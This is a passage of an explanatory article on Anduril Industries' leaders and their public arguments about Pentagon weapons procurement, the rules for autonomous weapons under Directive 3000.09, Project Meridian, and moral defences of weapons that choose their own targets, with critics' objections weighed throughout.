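# Anduril's leaders on autonomous weapons and how the Pentagon should buy them

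## Who leads Anduril, and what did Christian Brose argue in The Kill Chain?

Anduril Industries is an American weapons company based in Costa Mesa, California. Five people founded it in 2017, and by 2026 it employed about 7,000. It makes drones, missiles, autonomous submarines and surveillance towers. It also makes Lattice, the software that combines sensor data and directs the machines. Its most important customer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

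Anduril's leaders argue in public much more than weapons makers usually do. They say that the United States has far too few weapons, that most of the new ones should be cheap and autonomous, and that the Pentagon takes too long to buy anything. One of them, Christian Brose, made the fullest early version of this case in his book *The Kill Chain* (2020).

Four men make most of Anduril's public statements. Palmer Luckey, the founder best known to the public, created the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset and sold his company, Oculus VR, to Facebook. He wanted Anduril to combine cheap hardware with sophisticated software, an approach that had worked for the headset, in an industry he considered stagnant. Trae Stephens, the chairman, worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, before he became a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He served on the Pentagon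 transition team after the 2016 election and later on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, also came from Palantir.

Christian Brose wrote speeches for Secretaries of State Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice, then advised Senator John McCain from 2009 to 2015. According to his author biography for *The Kill Chain*, he was staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2018, the youngest in its history. That committee drafts the Senate's version of the yearly bill that authorises military programmes, so Brose had spent years inside the system he later attacked. He was working for Anduril when the book came out, and was its chief strategy officer when he testified to a House committee in December 2024.

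All four stand to gain if the Pentagon takes their advice. In May 2026 investors put $5 billion into Anduril at a valuation of $61 billion, roughly 28 times its 2025 revenue of about $2.2 billion. That price makes sense only if governments eventually buy far more from the company than they do now. Stephens also has an interest through Founders Fund, which supplied Anduril's first money.

### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

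A weapon normally starts as a written requirement from one of the services. The Navy, for example, specifies how far a missile must fly, what it must be able to hit, and what conditions it must survive. The Navy then needs funding, and officials begin assembling each budget well over a year before the fiscal year it covers. The president sends the request to Congress, which funds research and development separately from procurement. The service then signs a development contract, usually with a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract and hires subcontractors. Engineers build prototypes and the military tests them. If the tests go well, the service signs a production contract, for which it needs procurement money.

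Each stage can take years, and a programme in a later stage may have to return to an earlier one. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in December 2025 that weapons programme offices had cited problems found in testing as a cause of delay. The Pentagon began rewriting parts of this sequence in 2025, but most major weapons in service today went through it.

The type of contract determines who pays when cost estimates are wrong. Suppose a firm expects to build a batch of drones for $100 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays whatever the work costs and adds a fee, say $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price of $108 million at the start, and it doesn't change.

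| Actual cost | Cost-plus: government pays | Cost-plus: firm earns | Fixed-price: government pays | Fixed-price: firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $98 million | $8 million | $108 million | $18 million |
| $100 million | $108 million | $8 million | $108 million | $8 million |
| $130 million | $138 million | $8 million | $108 million | a loss of $22 million |

The cost-plus firm earns the same $8 million in every row, so it has little reason to economise. It may even have a reason to spend more, since an expensive programme gives it a higher starting point when it negotiates the fee on the next one. The fixed-price firm keeps what it saves, but it has to name a price for something that perhaps nobody has built before, so a sensible firm will pad the bid or not bid at all. The Pentagon has therefore tended to use cost-plus contracts for risky development work and fixed-price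 contracts for producing designs it already understands.

New companies also face what people in the trade call the valley of death, the gap between a funded prototype and a production contract, where many products fail. Suppose a Pentagon innovation office uses research money to pay a start-up for a prototype, and the prototype works. No service has written a requirement for it, the procurement request for the coming year has already gone to Congress, and officials are well into preparing the next one. Even an enthusiastic customer may need two years to find production money, and meanwhile the start-up has to pay its engineers with nothing to sell. A company with rich investors can wait longer and can build products before anyone orders them. In the *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024), his testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Brose emphasized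 that Anduril spends its own money this way.

### The extra rules for autonomous weapons

A weapon that picks its own targets needs another set of approvals on top of these, under Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 version defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." This includes weapons that a person monitors and can stop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised".

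A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone launched to hit any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

This boundary is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The 2023 wording doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks presumed to be from that formation. If the swarm then hits an unlawful target, it's also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

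Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is engineered. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can recognise and track targets and work in swarms, and the company has marketed them with an operator who supervises and can step in. But Schimpf said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each attack. Just Security interprets this to mean that the military uses the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could plausibly count as autonomous.

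The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, explains that human judgment means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and it must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.

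Autonomous weapons then need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must sign off, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The main exemptions from this review cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack, provided those systems target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need".

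The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service says so directly because a number of news reports had claimed otherwise. An official may field such a weapon after completing the required paperwork and testing and getting signatures from senior officials.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden years, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the Pentagon would rush the revision. The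 update was still pending in late July, so the 2023 text remained in force at least until then. By law the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, it must also report any waiver.

### Brose's case against the force America has

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to American University's *Book Review*, Brose divides it into three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking an action that achieves the objective. His central claim is that a military is as good as its ability to complete this chain faster than the enemy, repeatedly and under attack, and that ships and aircraft matter only for what they contribute to it.

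Suppose an enemy missile launcher stops for ten minutes, fires and drives off. A satellite spots it at once, but the picture goes to an analyst, who passes coordinates to a headquarters, which looks for an aircraft with the right weapon. All this takes twenty minutes, and by then the launcher has gone. Buying more aircraft, or stealthier ones, would not help, because the delay lies in the links between the machines. Yet an admiral or congressman who counts ships and jets would report that the force had grown stronger. Brose thinks Washington has made roughly this mistake for decades, paying for better platforms and neglecting what connects them.

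His evidence that the mistake could be fatal comes largely from war games. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* traces the book to a series of them in 2017, and Brose writes that over the previous decade the United States had lost almost every war game against China. In his account of how a war with China might open, attacks on satellites and networks cut American units off from one another, waves of missiles hit the bases in Japan and Guam, and the aircraft carriers have to retreat until their jets are too far away to affect the fight. Much of the rest of the force has to cross thousands of miles of ocean under attack.

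A war game tests a set of assumptions about ranges, accuracy and political choices, and outsiders can't check the assumptions that are classified. A long run of defeats shows that a plan is weak under assumptions the designers found reasonable, but it doesn't give the odds of losing a war. In his 2024 testimony, Brose used war games to make a narrower claim that is easier to check: the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of fighting China. Readers can compare that with the fiscal 2024 budget request, which by his count asked for 118 long-range anti-ship missiles and 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles. People can debate the exact day on which stocks would run out, but there is much less doubt that a country buying 34 missiles of one type a year can't replace heavy losses quickly.

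Brose calls the weapons bought in these small numbers "exquisite", meaning very capable, very expensive and few. In his account, the United States could rely on weapons it couldn't replace because, after the Cold War, it faced no rival able to destroy its forces in large numbers. The Pentagon started new designs so rarely that officials loaded each one with every feature they might want for a generation. The extra features raised the price, so the Pentagon bought fewer weapons and started new designs even less often, which gave officials more reason to add features to each one. China, he argues, has built a military designed specifically to destroy these few irreplaceable weapons.

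He wants to add large numbers of cheaper, networked, largely autonomous machines, with people still in command of them, because an enemy has only a handful of kill chains to complete if American power rests on a handful of big ships and bases. Spreading the same sensors and missiles over a thousand small craft would force the enemy to find, choose and hit a thousand targets, most of which aren't worth an expensive missile, and the US could tolerate losing some of them. The craft would have to be largely autonomous because no military has the crews to steer thousands of vehicles by hand.

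Brose told the committee that small drones like those used in Ukraine would not be enough in the Pacific, where machines need far more range, power, payload and survivability. Those qualities made the old weapons expensive, and the argument about kill chains can't show whether new machines can have enough of them and stay cheap. That depends on engineering and factories. Brose does not propose scrapping the existing force. In 2024 he said that America still needs exquisite systems, but that they are insufficient alone.

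The other weak point is the network. RAND's *Book Review* (2020) opens with the $6 billion that the US military spent between 1996 and 2011 to develop and field a new tactical radio. The Pentagon wanted a family of radios that would let all the services talk to one another, but in 2011 it cancelled the main version for ground vehicles. This supports Brose's case about procurement, but it also shows that people in the Pentagon had seen the need for better links long before he wrote, and had struggled to make them work despite spending heavily. More autonomy would ease the problem, since a machine that can find its own way needs fewer messages. But once jamming cuts the machine off from its operator, it either gives up targets that nobody has yet chosen for it or chooses them itself, which brings it under the rules for autonomous weapons.

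### Who is to blame?

Brose blames several groups for how little changed despite such a plain danger. Members of Congress protect the production lines that employ their voters. The services promote officers who have spent their careers flying fighters or commanding ships, and those officers understandably ask for better fighters and ships. Established contractors earn their money from the programmes they already hold. His 2024 testimony is harsher about industry. He said that hard-to-build weapons keep competitors out, and that under cost-plus contracts firms charge the extra expense to the government. He also faulted the government for slow certification and testing. The publisher's summary of *The Kill Chain* names "the sheer inertial force of the status quo" as the biggest obstacle.

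*Christian Brose, The Kill Chain*, a review from the Modern War Institute at West Point, takes up this point, beginning with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as rule by Nobody. The reviewer grants that blaming the system is often more accurate than blaming the people in it, but, as Arendt saw, nobody then answers for the result. Applied to Brose, the objection is that his book names inertia as the main culprit, and since inertia can't be fired, voted out or sued, readers get a diagnosis but no one to hold accountable.

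The objection applies more to the word "inertia" than to the details of Brose's account. A senator who votes to save an obsolete aircraft and a contractor who prefers a hard-to-build design are making individual choices, and Brose describes the rewards that make those choices attractive. But the objection does weaken any hope that a louder warning will be enough. McCain chaired the Armed Services Committee, had Brose running its staff, and made Pentagon reform a main cause. Two years after Brose left that job, he published a book saying that the United States was still playing a losing game. If the people in the system are responding reasonably to its rewards, then reform has to change those rewards, and Anduril is among the firms that would benefit.

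## Why do they say the Pentagon buys too slowly, and what would they change?

In 2022 Anduril published a manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, with its plan for changing those rewards. That June, Stephens (2022) condensed it into an article of the same title for the website War on the Rocks. He cited Mike Griffin, who said in 2018, as the Pentagon's research chief, that the United States took 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, while China took less than seven. Stephens doesn't explain how Griffin got these averages, which depend on which weapons you include and when you start counting, so they are probably best taken as an informed official's estimate.

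Anduril traces the delay to Robert McNamara, who came to the Pentagon from Ford in 1961 and brought in a new budgeting system. Officials forecast what the military will need, divide those needs into programmes, and request money for each programme years ahead. According to Anduril's manifesto, reprinted in *Anduril releases mission document* on Eric Lofgren's defence procurement blog, Acquisition Talk, this seemed sensible because McNamara thought weapons technology had become fairly stable. He also did not expect the Soviet Union to surprise the US with new technology. Detailed plans made years in advance waste little under those conditions, but they commit the military to old parts if sensors and software improve every few months.

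McNamara's budget reform can't be the whole explanation for slow buying, because the F-16, the first GPS satellites and the first stealth aircraft all appeared within about twenty years of it. The loss of competitors may also be a cause. Mergers reduced the industry from more than 75 firms to five big ones over two decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Shyam Sankar of Palantir dates the split between commercial technology and defence to a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon leaders told contractors to expect those mergers. Stephens also complains about concentration. He says that the ten largest firms take more than 80 percent of the industry's revenue and that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts have a single bidder. If the mergers are the main cause of the slowness, a quicker budget would help only if it also brought in new bidders.

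The manifesto lists five failures. The Pentagon puts companies through a long bureaucratic process and makes them work to burdensome specifications. The companies spend little of their own money on research. Officials reward good proposals over good performance, and they tolerate failing programmes for years. Stephens attributes this tolerance to sunk costs. Once deliveries slip, cancelling the contract would waste billions and perhaps bankrupt the contractor, so the government pays more to keep going.

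Stephens says that defence firms spend 1 to 4 percent of revenue on their own research, while major technology companies spend 10 to 20 percent. The 1 to 4 percent understates how much research defence firms do, because it excludes the money the government pays them to develop weapons. But Stephens objects to that arrangement, because under it firms research what the government has already specified.

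Anduril made five recommendations:

1. Put software first, with large programmes of its own and prime contracts for software companies.
2. Choose new systems through contests of performance, give the winner a meaningful contract quickly, and hold the contest again often.
3. Let companies keep more of the rights to their software, especially in small programmes.
4. Loosen contracting timelines so that new companies can cross the valley of death.
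5. Make use of existing programmes, presumably so that a new product needn't wait for a budget line of its own.

### The exchange on offer

Under this approach, the company pays for development, then sells the finished product at a fixed price, "off the shelf" in Stephens's phrase, and keeps more rights to the software. The Pentagon avoids paying for failed products, but it gives up much of its say over the design and some control over what it has bought.

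If the Pentagon buys software with broad rights, it can hand the source code to another company to repair or extend, whereas with narrow rights it can run the program but has to go back to the original maker for changes. Federal rules tie these rights largely to who paid for development, so a company that funds its own work starts with a strong claim to keep them. Anduril wants officials to weigh the drawbacks of demanding broader rights as well as the benefits.

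In *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, his September testimony to a House armed services subcommittee, Schimpf (2023) focused on how companies compete for contracts. He wanted "bake-offs" between actual products instead of paper evaluations, with a production contract straight afterwards and frequent recompetition of large programmes. He told Congress that it had largely solved the "front door" problem, since research and prototype money had never been easier to get, and that the difficulty now was moving from prototype to production. He conceded that aircraft carriers will never have a true marketplace, but thought that sensors, undersea drones and munitions could.

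The parts of this exchange depend on each other. A sensible company won't spend its own money on a weapon unless a real production order is within reach. If the winner never has to compete again, it can raise its price once its rivals have given up, leaving the Pentagon dependent on a supplier again.

### Missiles and cars

In his December 2024 testimony, Brose also discussed how companies design weapons. He said America's weapons inventory is "literally missing a zero" and didn't think money alone could fix that. Ford could build B-24 bombers at Willow Run in the Second World War because they resembled commercial products, but its Detroit plant could never build a B-21. When Ukraine used up America's Stinger missiles, the estimated wait for new ones was two to three years, and even that required bringing workers out of retirement.

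His answer is to design weapons that ordinary workers can build from common parts. For a test vehicle it was building for the Air Force, Anduril replaced the usual cast-metal fuel tank with one made by a process that toy manufacturers use, and pressed the airframe the way other firms press fibreglass bathtubs. Its Dive submarines let water flood most of the hull and seal only the computer and other core components in small pressure vessels, so they don't need a large, expensive one. Fury, Anduril's uncrewed jet, has simple mechanical fasteners that need no special tools. Luckey said in an interview, "We need to design missiles that can be made in car factories" (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*).

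Brose supports his argument by comparing missile production with car production at Tesla. One Tesla factory makes 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each. The JASSM-ER, a stealthy, long-range cruise missile launched from aircraft, has a full production rate of 525 a year at $1.35 million each. In a year, the factory makes 208,000 to 260,000 cars, about 400 to 500 times the missile's rate. Each missile costs about 36 times as much as a car.

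The gap is much smaller if you multiply output by cost. The factory's cars come to $7.7 billion to $9.6 billion a year, which is 11 to 14 times the roughly $709 million for the missiles.

Much of the gap in numbers reflects what the customer ordered. By Brose's own count, the Pentagon requested 550 JASSM-ERs for fiscal 2024, which is about a year's production. A manufacturer with one main customer has no reason to build a line for 5,000 missiles, let alone 200,000, when the customer wants 550. Tesla's output grew 23-fold in seven years because people kept buying the cars. (The causation runs the other way too, since the Pentagon would presumably order more missiles if they cost less.)

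Small orders also explain some of the price, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Unit costs in manufacturing tend to fall by a fairly steady percentage each time output doubles. Raising the missile's production from 525 a year to 208,000 would take about 8.6 doublings. If each one cut the unit cost by 15 percent, the missile would cost roughly $330,000, still nine times as much as the car. At a more generous 20 percent, it would cost about $200,000, more than five times as much. The percentages are guesses, but under either one, orders as large as the car's would remove most of the difference in dollars and still leave the missile far more expensive.

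The rest of the difference comes from the product and how its makers designed it. A JASSM-ER carries a jet engine and a heavy warhead, and it has to get past air defences and work the first time after years in storage. Brose also calls both figures a "cost" without saying whether the JASSM-ER figure includes the manufacturer's profit.

The same arithmetic does support his narrower point that bigger orders alone are an expensive way to increase production tenfold. Making 5,250 JASSM-ERs a year would cut the cost of each missile to about $790,000 under the 15 percent assumption, but it would raise the yearly bill from $0.7 billion to $4.1 billion. A design that is easier to build could well cost less, but a car is a poor guide to how much less.

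### Objections

The larger autonomous machines that Brose wants for the Pacific may still fall short of exquisite weapons in range and payload. How much that matters depends partly on whether the Pentagon runs out of money or bombers first. If 80 percent of $1.35 million missiles reached their targets, and only 30 percent of simpler $300,000 missiles did, each hit would cost about $1.7 million with the expensive missile and $1 million with the cheap one. But a bomber carrying 24 missiles would get about 19 hits with the expensive missiles and seven with the cheap ones. The Pentagon should therefore buy the cheap missile if it is short of money, but it may not want to if it is short of bombers that can get within range, unless the cheap missiles can launch from something else.

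Self-funded development isn't free to the taxpayer either, because the company has to recover the cost in the price. Suppose a firm spends $200 million developing a missile that costs $200,000 to build. If it sells 1,000, it must charge $400,000 apiece to break even, and the Pentagon pays $400 million in total, the same as if it had funded development separately. If it sells 10,000, the break-even price drops to $220,000. Investors will also want a return, and some compensation for the products that failed.

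Schimpf replies that companies spending "on our own dime" work more efficiently than they do under cost-type contracts. That seems plausible, and the Pentagon also doesn't pay for a failed project unless the company recovers the loss through other sales. But the savings from efficiency and the transfer of risk have to exceed what investors charge for taking that risk. The model also suits products that are close to sale. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that responded to the manifesto, traces GPS and the internet to defence-related investment, and Stephens admires both. A start-up seems unlikely to have paid for either before a customer existed.

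The dispute over software rights is about lock-in. If only Anduril can change the software, the Pentagon can't easily switch suppliers when the price goes up. To address this, Anduril proposes in its manifesto that the government take more control in larger programmes and require open interfaces, the published rules by which one program exchanges data with another. Open interfaces make it easier to replace a radar or a drone connected to Lattice, but replacing Lattice itself is much harder, because the new supplier would have to rebuild every connection and the soldiers would have to learn another system.

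In Acquisition Talk, Lofgren raised a different objection, that the manifesto blames McNamara's budgeting system but proposes few changes to it. He wanted flexible budgets for groups of related programmes. Under the usual system, an official whose drone fails its tests can't simply spend the drone's money on a jammer that works, because Congress provided it for the drone. Similarly, officials can't promptly give the winner of a contest a production contract if they have no money for it. Schimpf moved closer to Lofgren's position in 2023, when he asked Congress to let the officials who run contests "rapidly align resources to reward success."

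### What the Pentagon adopted

The Pentagon has since moved in Lofgren's direction as well as Anduril's. An April 2025 executive order directed it to prefer commercial products, which is close to Stephens's call to buy off the shelf. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that new portfolio acquisition executives would each oversee a group of related programmes, with more freedom to make trade-offs and move money between them, though Congress still limits how they can move money. His plan also called for keeping two qualified suppliers for critical parts of a programme into initial production. This preserves some competition, but less than regularly reopening the contest would. Lofgren and others had wanted such changes for years, so their similarity to Anduril's proposals doesn't show that Anduril caused them.

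Brose had also complained of slow, onerous testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. That cut is hard to reconcile with buying finished weapons that companies design on their own, because independent testing is then the buyer's best protection against paying for something that doesn't work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points out that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

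The Army's largest agreement with Anduril is a good test of the call for frequent recompetition. On 13 March 2026, the U.S. Army (2026) announced a single contract to replace more than 120 procurement actions for the company's commercial products. It runs for five years, and the Army can extend it for another five. The Army can spend up to $20 billion under the contract but has not committed to spending that much. Spread evenly over ten years, the maximum would come to $2 billion a year, nearly as much as Anduril's revenue in 2025. Fortune (2026) also reported a new $87 million contract that month, less than half a percent of the $20 billion maximum.

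The Army's enterprise agreement with Anduril includes several of the changes Anduril's leaders want. DefenseScoop reported that the deal is firm fixed-price, with work and funding set order by order. The Army gets larger discounts as it spends more, and it expects the agreed prices and terms to save weeks of negotiation. Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026) likens the arrangement to the Army's earlier one with Palantir and notes that it focuses mainly on Lattice.

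In its announcement, the Army didn't schedule a new competition for the work the contract already covers, and at five years it will decide only whether to extend the contract. It can stop ordering whenever it likes, and it promised that the contract "will not substitute for competition on any future programs". But the contract's convenience also discourages competition, because most busy officials who need counter-drone software will order it from Anduril at an agreed price rather than spend months comparing suppliers.

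Lock-in makes this worse, because a rival would have to reproduce the data connections that make Lattice useful. The Army advertises Lattice's existing connections with "hundreds of Joint and Army systems", and the contract announcement quoted by DefenseScoop describes the software as both "proprietary" and "open-architecture". Under the manifesto's own rule, a programme this large should give the government greater control over the software, but the Army's announcement gives no terms on software rights. The agreement delivers the speed and fixed prices that Anduril asked for, but it leaves the Army to decide how often to reopen the work to competition. How much the promise meant will depend on how many later orders follow a real contest.

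### Project Meridian

Luckey now also formally advises the Pentagon on what it will need. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future battlefields and the weapons needed to dominate them. Luckey leads it with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is a large military contractor, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. According to Terrill, Hegseth said the project was about identifying the domains to conquer and the capabilities to master, "not about developing new strategies or new policies."

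Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on 2 November. In their *Complaint* (2026), they allege that Meridian breaks the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees with outside members to have a charter, open their meetings and records to the public, and balance their membership. Meridian had already met at least twice in private. The groups argue that Musk and Luckey have large financial interests in the outcome, and that none of the announced members would represent concerns about the risks and costs of relying on AI in war. Forster (2026) reported in *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* that the groups put Anduril's defence contracts at around $25 billion. That figure probably includes contract ceilings such as the Army's, since it is more than ten times Anduril's 2025 revenue.

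Hegseth's assurance that Meridian won't write policy does little to meet the concern, because Meridian's findings could still shape the requirements that new weapons programmes start from. A company that builds autonomous weapons with its own money gains a great deal if the Pentagon then decides it needs them. But people who build weapons know things about them that officials don't, and the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask. The law lets interested people advise, on condition that others can see the advice and that the committee includes people with different views.

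The Pentagon did not immediately answer Forster's request for comment. Its defence seems to be that Meridian isn't the kind of committee the law covers. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO said the department was presenting Meridian as "some kind of contractor-like service", but that Hegseth's memo describes its work differently.

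POGO, known for exposing the Pentagon's $436 hammers, shares Anduril's low opinion of how the Pentagon has spent its money. CREW's *Watchdogs seek ruling to halt Pentagon panel stacked with defense industry insiders* (2026) criticizes decades of waste on expensive weapons that failed to deliver, much as Brose does, but the groups expect Meridian to make the waste worse. In mid-November they asked the court to halt the project until it complies with the law, preserve its records, and stop the Pentagon from relying on its recommendations, which are due on 28 January 2027.

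## How do they defend weapons that select and attack targets?

Luckey came to Project Meridian with firm views on whether future weapons should choose their own targets. "I love killer robots," he said in the Q&A after *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (2025), his TED talk that April. He and his colleagues argue that such weapons deter war, that they can spare civilians, that remotely controlled weapons won't work against a strong enemy, and that a person remains responsible for what autonomous ones do. But the four men don't all defend the same kind of weapon.

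### What each would leave to a machine

Schimpf gives the most detail. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (2025), an interview with the investor David George, he imagines telling a team of drones to search an area for ships. The drones choose their own routes, cover for any that are lost, recognise targets and report back. In a raid on an airfield, they would also find threats but ask a person whether to engage. He goes further when drones are attacking a base or vehicle, where he wants software to identify threats, suggest a response and then carry it out automatically. He doesn't say whether a soldier must approve each suggestion.

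Schimpf said, "Nobody is talking about having full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies." Less than three months later, Luckey gave "You should never allow AI to decide who lives and who dies" as an example of something that sounds good to people who haven't examined the problem. He would judge each use by whether it is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it, and he didn't name any decision that a machine must never make. His examples include mines that choose which vehicles to destroy and AI-piloted fighters that react faster than any human could.

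Brose is more reluctant. In *The Kill Chain* he calls the use of killer robots "neither expected nor wanted", according to American University's review. He would have commanders train and test a machine until they trust it, then let it act within limits they set. The machine could choose a target if the commander had defined what counts as one. The book has a chapter called "Human Command, Machine Control", but The Strategy Bridge complains that Brose spends only a few paragraphs on ethics, mostly to present remote warfare as more ethical than the current approach.

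Stephens's 2022 article is about how to buy weapons, and it doesn't settle what limits he would put on autonomy. Schimpf's limits may change over time. He wants to automate predictable, mechanical tasks first and add more as trust grows, and he doesn't want to design anything that "precludes more advanced forms of this over time". He expects Anduril and the military to work out the limits together.

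### Would they prevent a war over Taiwan?

Luckey's TED talk opens with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Missiles destroy Taiwan's air bases, the United States has too few ships and jets and runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and Taiwan falls within weeks. Luckey then imagines the same war with autonomous weapons already stationed nearby. This time drones intercept the bombers and cruise missiles, uncrewed submarines and ships strike from unexpected directions, and no Chinese soldier gets ashore.

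His theory is that countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win, so an obvious ability to win prevents war. He doesn't think America can gain that ability by copying China, which he says has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity, or by sending millions of people to fight.

Luckey cites Ukraine as evidence in *I Saw the Future of War* (2025), a version of his speech at National Taiwan University that August. Drones costing a few thousand dollars each hit airfields deep inside Russia, and the threat from sea drones made Putin pull back his Black Sea Fleet.

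This is good evidence for cheap weapons in large numbers, but weaker evidence for autonomy or deterrence. By Luckey's own account, Ukrainian pilots carried out the airfield attack remotely. The drones also helped Ukraine resist an invasion that had already started. To support the theory of deterrence, you would need to know whether Putin would still have invaded if Ukraine had owned them in 2022. In Luckey's hopeful version of a war over Taiwan, China still attacks, so the weapons have not deterred it.

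His theory also makes secrecy a problem. China can count American ships from space, but it can't see how well a drone's software works, so its generals may doubt that the drones will work or think their own forces can jam them. A large fleet also takes years to build, and if China's leaders think their chance of winning is disappearing, they have a reason to attack before the fleet is ready.

Schimpf adds that autonomous weapons deter because they make fighting politically easier. An American threat to intervene is more believable when no American troops would be at risk. But they also make fighting politically easier for any other government that owns them, including one that wants to start a war. Schimpf thinks the overall effect is stabilising "if done well", mainly because defenders would have the weapons too.

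In *Demonstrating the Future of War*, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze object to the way Luckey makes his case. They argue that companies such as Anduril and Palantir use imagined wars and polished product videos to claim "epistemic authority", or recognition as experts on what future wars will be like. The scenarios make autonomy look like the only way to win and the moral choice, and the videos leave out civilians. The researchers also say that evidence from the field shows such technologies often fall short, with critical security flaws and frustrated users.

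Luckey's TED scenario could be right even though he sells weapons, and Brose's war games pointed to similar American weaknesses. But the scenario isn't evidence that Anduril's weapons would fix those weaknesses, because Luckey decided what both sides would do and how well everything worked. He doesn't seem to have answered Vanderborght and Nadibaidze directly, though he came closest in a May interview for the Hoover Institution (2026). "Don't trust me," he said, pointing out that he makes billions from weapons, and he told doubters to ask the military people who use them, such as the Air Force unit flying Fury. That's reasonable advice, but most people can't ask, and a unit whose job is to find uses for an aircraft isn't the most neutral judge of it.

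### The school bus and the land mine

Luckey's best-known moral argument is that there is "no moral high ground" in refusing to use AI if that leaves a mine unable to tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. An ordinary mine already attacks without anyone deciding to kill that particular victim, and fewer children would die if it had a sensor that could recognise a bus and nothing else changed.

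Critics reply that mines are a very low standard. More than 150 countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because a child can set one off as well as a soldier can. Luckey didn't mention the ban in his answer, and it doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, the kind in his example. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

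A bigger problem is that commanders may use a better mine in more places. Suppose a smart mine system recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If 20 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles use a track near the front in a month, the system attacks 19 tanks and almost certainly no civilian vehicles. On a main road used by 20 tanks and 20,000 civilian vehicles, the same system attacks 19 tanks and about 20 civilian vehicles. A responsible commander would never put ordinary mines on that road, so the more accurate weapon could kill more civilians.

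*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that a laboratory score can't show whether a weapon is reliable enough, because that also depends on who uses it and where. The paper argues that unreliability limits how, when and where people may use autonomous weapons, but it doesn't conclude that nobody should use them.

In the Hoover interview, Luckey discusses a much easier case, saying he would bet his life that his software won't mistake a fishing boat for a Chinese destroyer. He is probably right in ordinary conditions, because a destroyer has a distinctive outline, heat signature, radio emissions and wake. Trucks and soldiers trying to surrender are harder to recognize. Armies and farmers may drive the same model of truck, for example. Schimpf agreed that recognition is "very, very hard" against an enemy who constantly tries to deceive you.

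Correctly identifying a target is also not enough to make an attack lawful. Even if a system recognizes a tank parked beside a hospital, a commander must consider whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze note that such decisions require human judgment as well as data. They warn that people under pressure tend to defer to the machine, which would weaken that judgment even when a person formally approves the attack.

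### Could people keep control in a fast war?

Luckey thinks remote control won't work because there would be too many machines to steer by hand, as Brose also argues, and because an enemy could disable them all by jamming the radio link. Speed is a third reason, and Schimpf's work against drones shows it best. He says that a unit often needs three people to stop a drone, one each for the radar, the camera and the weapon, and that they may have only minutes to do it. Drones now threaten every vehicle, and the army can't put three specialists in each one.

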